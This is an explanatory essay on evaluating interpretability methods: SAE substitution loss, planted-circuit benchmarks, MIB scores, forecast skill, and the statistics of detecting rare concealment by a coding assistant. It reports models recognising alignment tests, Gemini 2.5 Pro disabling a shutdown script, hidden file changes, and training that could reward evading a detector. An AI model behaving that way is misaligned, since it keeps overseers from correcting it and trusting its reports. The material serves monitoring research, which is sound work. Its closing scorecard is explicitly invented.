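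Gao concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker ones. His team's weight-sparse models passed one of these. Their circuits kept working when the rest of the model was fixed at its average over the whole training text, which is a harsher test than using an average over similar sentences. Even in those models, randomly chosen neurons are much harder to interpret than the ones in the circuits.

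Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Neel Nanda's team stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which it can score today and which stand in for a goal it can't yet test. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting and probes, and uses complicated ones only when those fail.

Its main example, also used in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

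But the 8% depends on which vector is used. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't bring out the misbehaviour. A vector could also cause misbehaviour as a side effect, which would look the same in the results.

The two goals lead to different measures of success. Gao's is whether the model still performs well when explanations replace parts of its computation, and DeepMind's is whether a method beats simpler ones on a useful task. DeepMind's researchers regret spending much of 2024 on reducing SAE reconstruction error, because they didn't know what a lower but nonzero error would allow them to do. They acknowledge that proxy tasks can mislead as well. For example, a lie detector that only recognised statements like "I should lie now" could pass its test but miss strategic deception.

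One reader of Gao's post objected that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. This is hard in practice because some parts of a model take over when others are ablated, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

For the concealment detector, the pragmatic measure is closer to what the developer needs, because catching hidden file changes doesn't require knowing how the assistant writes French. But a task can expose only the kinds of failure its designers thought to include. A full account could in principle expose the others, although a developer can't use a measure to choose between methods if they all score zero on it.

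### Substitution loss

One of the weaker measures tests how much a dictionary leaves out. Researchers run the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations, without adding the error back, and record how much the model's loss on ordinary text rises. They often report the result as a share of the damage done by ablating the layer entirely. If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.2 with the SAE and 10 with the layer ablated, then

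loss recovered = (10 − 3.2) / (10 − 3.0) = 6.8 / 7.0 = 97%

This sounds nearly perfect because the baseline is a model badly damaged by ablation. If a less damaging ablation gave a loss of 5, the same SAE would recover only 90%.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed asking how much computation it would take to train a model with the same loss as the patched one. Suppose that loss falls in proportion to compute to the power 0.05, so that each doubling of compute lowers it by about 3.4%. Then

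compute of the equal model / original compute = (3.0 / 3.2)^(1/0.05) = 0.9375²⁰ ≈ 0.28

By this measure, a model patched with the SAE that recovers 97% of the loss matches one trained on just over a quarter of the compute. With an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.05, it would match one trained on 52% of the compute, so researchers need the real curve of loss against compute for each model they test.

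The OpenAI team applied the measure to GPT-4, using an SAE with 16 million features at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the patched model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. This June 2024 result covers one layer of one model, so it is now useful mainly as a warning about percentages of loss recovered relative to zero ablation.

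Other small increases in loss also look larger when converted to training compute. Tigges and colleagues found that setting most neuron activations in a Qwen model to zero raised its loss by 2.9%. If the exponent were again 0.05, that increase would be equivalent to losing about 44% of the training compute.

Substitution loss is an average, so it can hide the failures that matter most for monitoring. If a concept affects one token in 100,000, and a dictionary without it adds 5 to the loss on that token, the average loss rises by only 0.00005.

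A low loss doesn't guarantee readable features either. With enough features, an SAE could place one near every possible activation and use a single feature at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that this would give a perfect reconstruction with no useful structure. Replacing one layer also doesn't show how errors build up when dictionaries replace several layers, as in the replacement models used for circuit tracing.

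### Planting a known circuit

No measure of loss can establish that a circuit is the one the model uses. To check that, researchers need models whose circuits they already know, for example because they wrote the circuits themselves.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler of the same name that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The compiler first lists the program's operations and works out which values each one can take. Operations on a single position become MLP blocks, and operations that gather information from other positions become attention heads. Tracr then arranges these blocks in layers and gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others.

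For example, the program in Miller and colleagues' ablation test computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". On the input "xacx", an MLP block writes 1, 0, 0, 1 to mark each "x". An attention head then averages the marks up to each position and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 hold the input, one holds the marks, and one holds the averages.

Compiled models are a poor test for SAEs because they have no superposition. Most of their weights and activations are zero, unlike those of trained models. Lindner and colleagues forced some superposition by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, but the inactive parts of the model still do nothing.

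In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to contain chosen circuits. They assigned each step of a known program to particular heads or MLP blocks. During training, they ran the program and the transformer on the same input, replaced the value of a step in both with its value from another input, and penalised any difference between the two outputs.

This alone isn't enough, because the training never copies values into the unassigned parts. Suppose a network computes 3x + 2 in unit a, as it should, but also has unassigned units b = x and c = −x, and outputs a + b + c. On the input 1, it correctly outputs 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Copying a from a run on the input 4 also gives the correct output, 14 + 1 − 1 = 14. But copying b instead gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although b shouldn't affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for any change in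 the output when they copy an unassigned part.

Of their 86 models, 85 run small programs and one runs a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The trained models' weights are distributed much like those of ordinary small transformers. An automatic circuit search also behaves more like it does on ordinary models when it is run on the trained models than when it is run on compiled ones.

Planted circuits still differ from learned ones in important ways. Training of the planted models continues until no unassigned part changes the answer on the validation data, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths on almost every prompt they traced. The planted models also have unusually small gradients, which puts gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they might not have elsewhere. When Gupta and colleagues set unassigned parts to zero, the output changed. They suggest the planted circuits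 may not be entirely true, although zero ablation is also unreliable.

Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of their tests because each model performs only one task and so has too few concepts to need superposition. They regard the collection as a minimum standard, since a method that can't recover these circuits is unlikely to give faithful results on a large model. But a method that recovers them could still fail on a model that performs thousands of tasks at once.

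### What MIB scores

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses one model with a planted circuit and four ordinary models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. One part compares methods for finding circuits. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, and *MIB* plots their faithfulness against their size. The CMD score is the area between this curve and a faithfulness of 1, so zero is best.

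If a method's circuits recovered nothing until they contained half of the connections, then improved steadily to a perfect score, its CMD would be 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random circuits scored about 0.75. On IOI, the best methods scored between 0.01 and 0.03.

CMD can't show whether a method finds circuits small enough for a person to read, because circuits with fewer than 1% of the connections take up only a hundredth of the scale. A method that failed completely below that size and succeeded perfectly above it would score about 0.01, as good as the best results.

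On the planted IOI circuit, Mueller and colleagues could check each method's choice of connections directly, by measuring the AUC for telling connections inside the circuit from those outside it. The best method, a form of integrated gradients, reached 0.81. Patching every connection individually scored only 0.28, worse than random, although it was among the best methods for GPT-2 small's own IOI circuit, with a CMD of 0.02. Patching is slow, so they had to use fewer examples for it, which may partly explain its low score. Even so, a good faithfulness score on an ordinary model evidently doesn't guarantee that the same method will find a known circuit.

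*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. Averaging the scores from several methods worked well, as did dropping connections whose effect changed sign when the researchers resampled the data. The largest gains were on a second score, the area under the faithfulness curve, for which higher is better. The averaging method scored 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, so its circuits preferred the correct name more than twice as strongly as the whole model did. Such circuits help to find the parts that favour an answer, but they match the model's behaviour poorly. The paper gives no scores for the new methods on the planted circuit.

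The other part of MIB tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a model. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a model adds two numbers by carrying a one. It should carry in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If the researcher copies the supposed "carry" features from the second sum into a run on the first, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such interventions that give the predicted output.

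Mueller and colleagues tried this with public SAE features, with the plain dimensions of the residual stream, and with directions trained specifically for each variable. For the first two, they trained a mask to select the most useful units. They also tried copying the whole activation vector. These are the results at each method's best layer:

| Variable and model | Trained directions | Plain dimensions | SAE features | Whole vector |
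|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 72% | 62% |
| Position of the right answer to a science question, Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| Position of the right answer to a colour question, Gemma 2 2B | 93% | 84% | 65% | 77% |
| Carried one, Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 58% | 55% | 45% |

The trained directions had an advantage because they were trained to optimise this score. The comparison with plain dimensions is stronger evidence against SAEs, because the residual stream has no special axes and its dimensions should be an arbitrary choice of units. However, a mask can combine many dimensions, so the result doesn't mean that individual dimensions have clear meanings.

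The test with cities also measures side effects. Half of its prompts are about the attribute that the intervention should change, and half are about another one. After a researcher gives Paris the country features of Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. An intervention that changes both attributes or neither gets about 50%, so the score doesn't show whether an intervention missed intended changes or caused side effects. A score of 72% could mean that 44% of the intended changes worked and nothing else changed, or that 72% worked and 28% of the other answers changed too.

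A low score can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. The models may not add by carrying a one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for addition didn't look like carrying either, since it combined an approximate sum with a last digit. The competition's only entry for this part improved the scores with nonlinear maps from activations to variables. Such maps might find structure that linear maps miss, but a flexible enough map could also compute the variable even if the model doesn't.

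MIB leaves out examples that the model answers wrongly. Its scores therefore don't show whether a method can explain the model's mistakes, which are often the reason for studying the model.

### Forecasts written in advance

If a circuit helps someone understand a model, it should help them predict what the model will do on a new prompt or after a new intervention. DeepMind's researchers recommend testing explanations with falsifiable predictions about behaviour. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, removing it should make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

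This is much like the test of attribution graphs on random prompts. To turn it into a score, the analyst and a second forecaster, who sees no activations, would each state the probability of a specified outcome before anyone runs the intervention. The Brier score, the average of (forecast probability − outcome)² with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, then allows a comparison:

skill = 1 − (Brier score with the circuit / Brier score without internals)

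A skill of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means the circuit added nothing, and a negative value means it made the forecasts worse.

The IOI circuit could have failed such a test on Nainani and colleagues' prompts, in which both names occur twice. A hypothetical analyst who expected the model to discard both names might have given "Mary" a probability of 50%, while someone who knew only that GPT-2 small almost always gets IOI sentences right might have said 90%. In the actual experiment, the model favoured "Mary" about 89% of the time. The first forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second about 0.10, so the circuit's skill would have been about −1.6.

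The forecaster without access to internals should be allowed to read the model's written reasoning and try other prompts, because both can be very informative. DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers made clear that shutdown did, it always complied. A circuit would have been worth the extra work only if it had predicted something beyond this.

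Someone without access to a model's internals has little basis for predicting the effect of a change to its activations. A fair baseline for these predictions is the average effect of equally large changes to random features. Circuit graphs tend to do well on interventions similar to the ones used to build them, so the test should include new intervention strengths, new combinations of features and reworded prompts.

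High skill would not prove that only this circuit fits. The skill might also come from an experienced analyst's general knowledge of language models, so the second forecaster should have similar experience.

### Rare failures and updated models

Skill on a hundred interventions gives almost no information about a failure that occurs once in 10,000. If a method fails with probability p on each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

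p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the same limit requires about 47,000 trials.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 30,000 prompts come from 300 templates with 100 prompts each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for templated samples, they count as only about 590 independent prompts, and the limit rises to roughly 1 in 200. Even with independent trials, the limit applies only to the kind of text tested, not to inputs that a user finds by searching for ways to break the detector.

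A detector's false alarms are easier to measure than its misses, because harmless text is plentiful, while measuring misses requires real examples of a rare event. To show that a detector misses fewer than 5% of these events, a researcher needs about 60 examples without a miss. The concealment episodes in Claude Mythos Preview made up fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, so collecting 60 would take at least 6 million interactions and a way to recognise the episodes without relying on the detector. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take at least 3 billion interactions.

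Researchers can create examples faster by training a model to have a hidden goal, but then they need evidence that the detector behaves the same way on models that acquired the behaviour naturally. DeepMind's team holds work on models trained this way to a higher standard because the results may reflect only those models' quirks.

Each update to the model weakens the earlier evidence, because the trials tested the old version. The simplest check is to freeze the feature and its threshold and run both versions on the same texts. If the detector caught 950 of 1,000 examples before the update and catches 900 afterwards, its misses have doubled from 50 to 100, though the share it catches has fallen by only five percentage points.

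The risk is greater if developers train the model to lower the detector's score, because training can then reward both better behaviour and activations that evade the detector. A reader of Gao's post raised this problem and suggested that evasion would develop more slowly if developers used the score only to choose between approaches. Developers who train against one detector need a second one that they keep out of training.

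### A scorecard for an invented circuit

The scorecard below is a hypothetical example, and all its figures are made up. It is for a circuit of 60 features that is supposed to control whether a coding assistant tells the user about a file change.

| What the test measures | Result (invented) | Comparison (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: 400 random prompts that involve file changes | clear account of 120 (30%, margin of error about 4.5 points) | none |
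| Substitution loss: 2.50 intact, 2.56 with the SAE, 9.00 with the layer ablated | 99% recovered, equal to 62% of the training compute if the exponent is 0.05 | 100% for the intact model |
| The circuit alone, and the model without it | faithfulness 0.85, completeness 0.20 | random circuit of the same size: faithfulness 0.05 |
| The discovery method on planted circuits | AUC 0.80 | guessing: 0.50 |
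| Forecasts for 100 untried interventions | Brier score 0.12 | without internals: 0.16 (skill 25%) |
| Steering: the assistant reports the change | 82% of 200 prompts | written instruction: 90% |
| Side effects: answers to unrelated questions that change | 3% | random push of the same size: 1% |
| Missed concealment | 6 of 120 cases (5%, 95% interval about 2% to 11%) | linear probe: 4 of 120 |
| False alarms on independent harmless transcripts | 0 of 30,000 (below 1 in 10,000) | linear probe: 2 of 30,000 |
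| Missed concealment after a model update, nothing retuned | 18 of 120 cases (15%) | linear probe: 9 of 120 |

With these results, the developer could use the feature to choose transcripts for people to read. If one transcript in 100,000 contained concealment, 10 million transcripts would contain 100 cases. The detector would catch about 95 of them and raise at most about 1,000 false alarms, which a small team could check.

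The written instruction works more often than steering, so the developer should use it instead. The circuit improves forecasts, but the developer has a clear account of only 30% of the prompts and can't assume the forecasts will be as good on the rest. After the update, the detector misses three times as many cases, so it needs retuning and new tests before anyone relies on it again.
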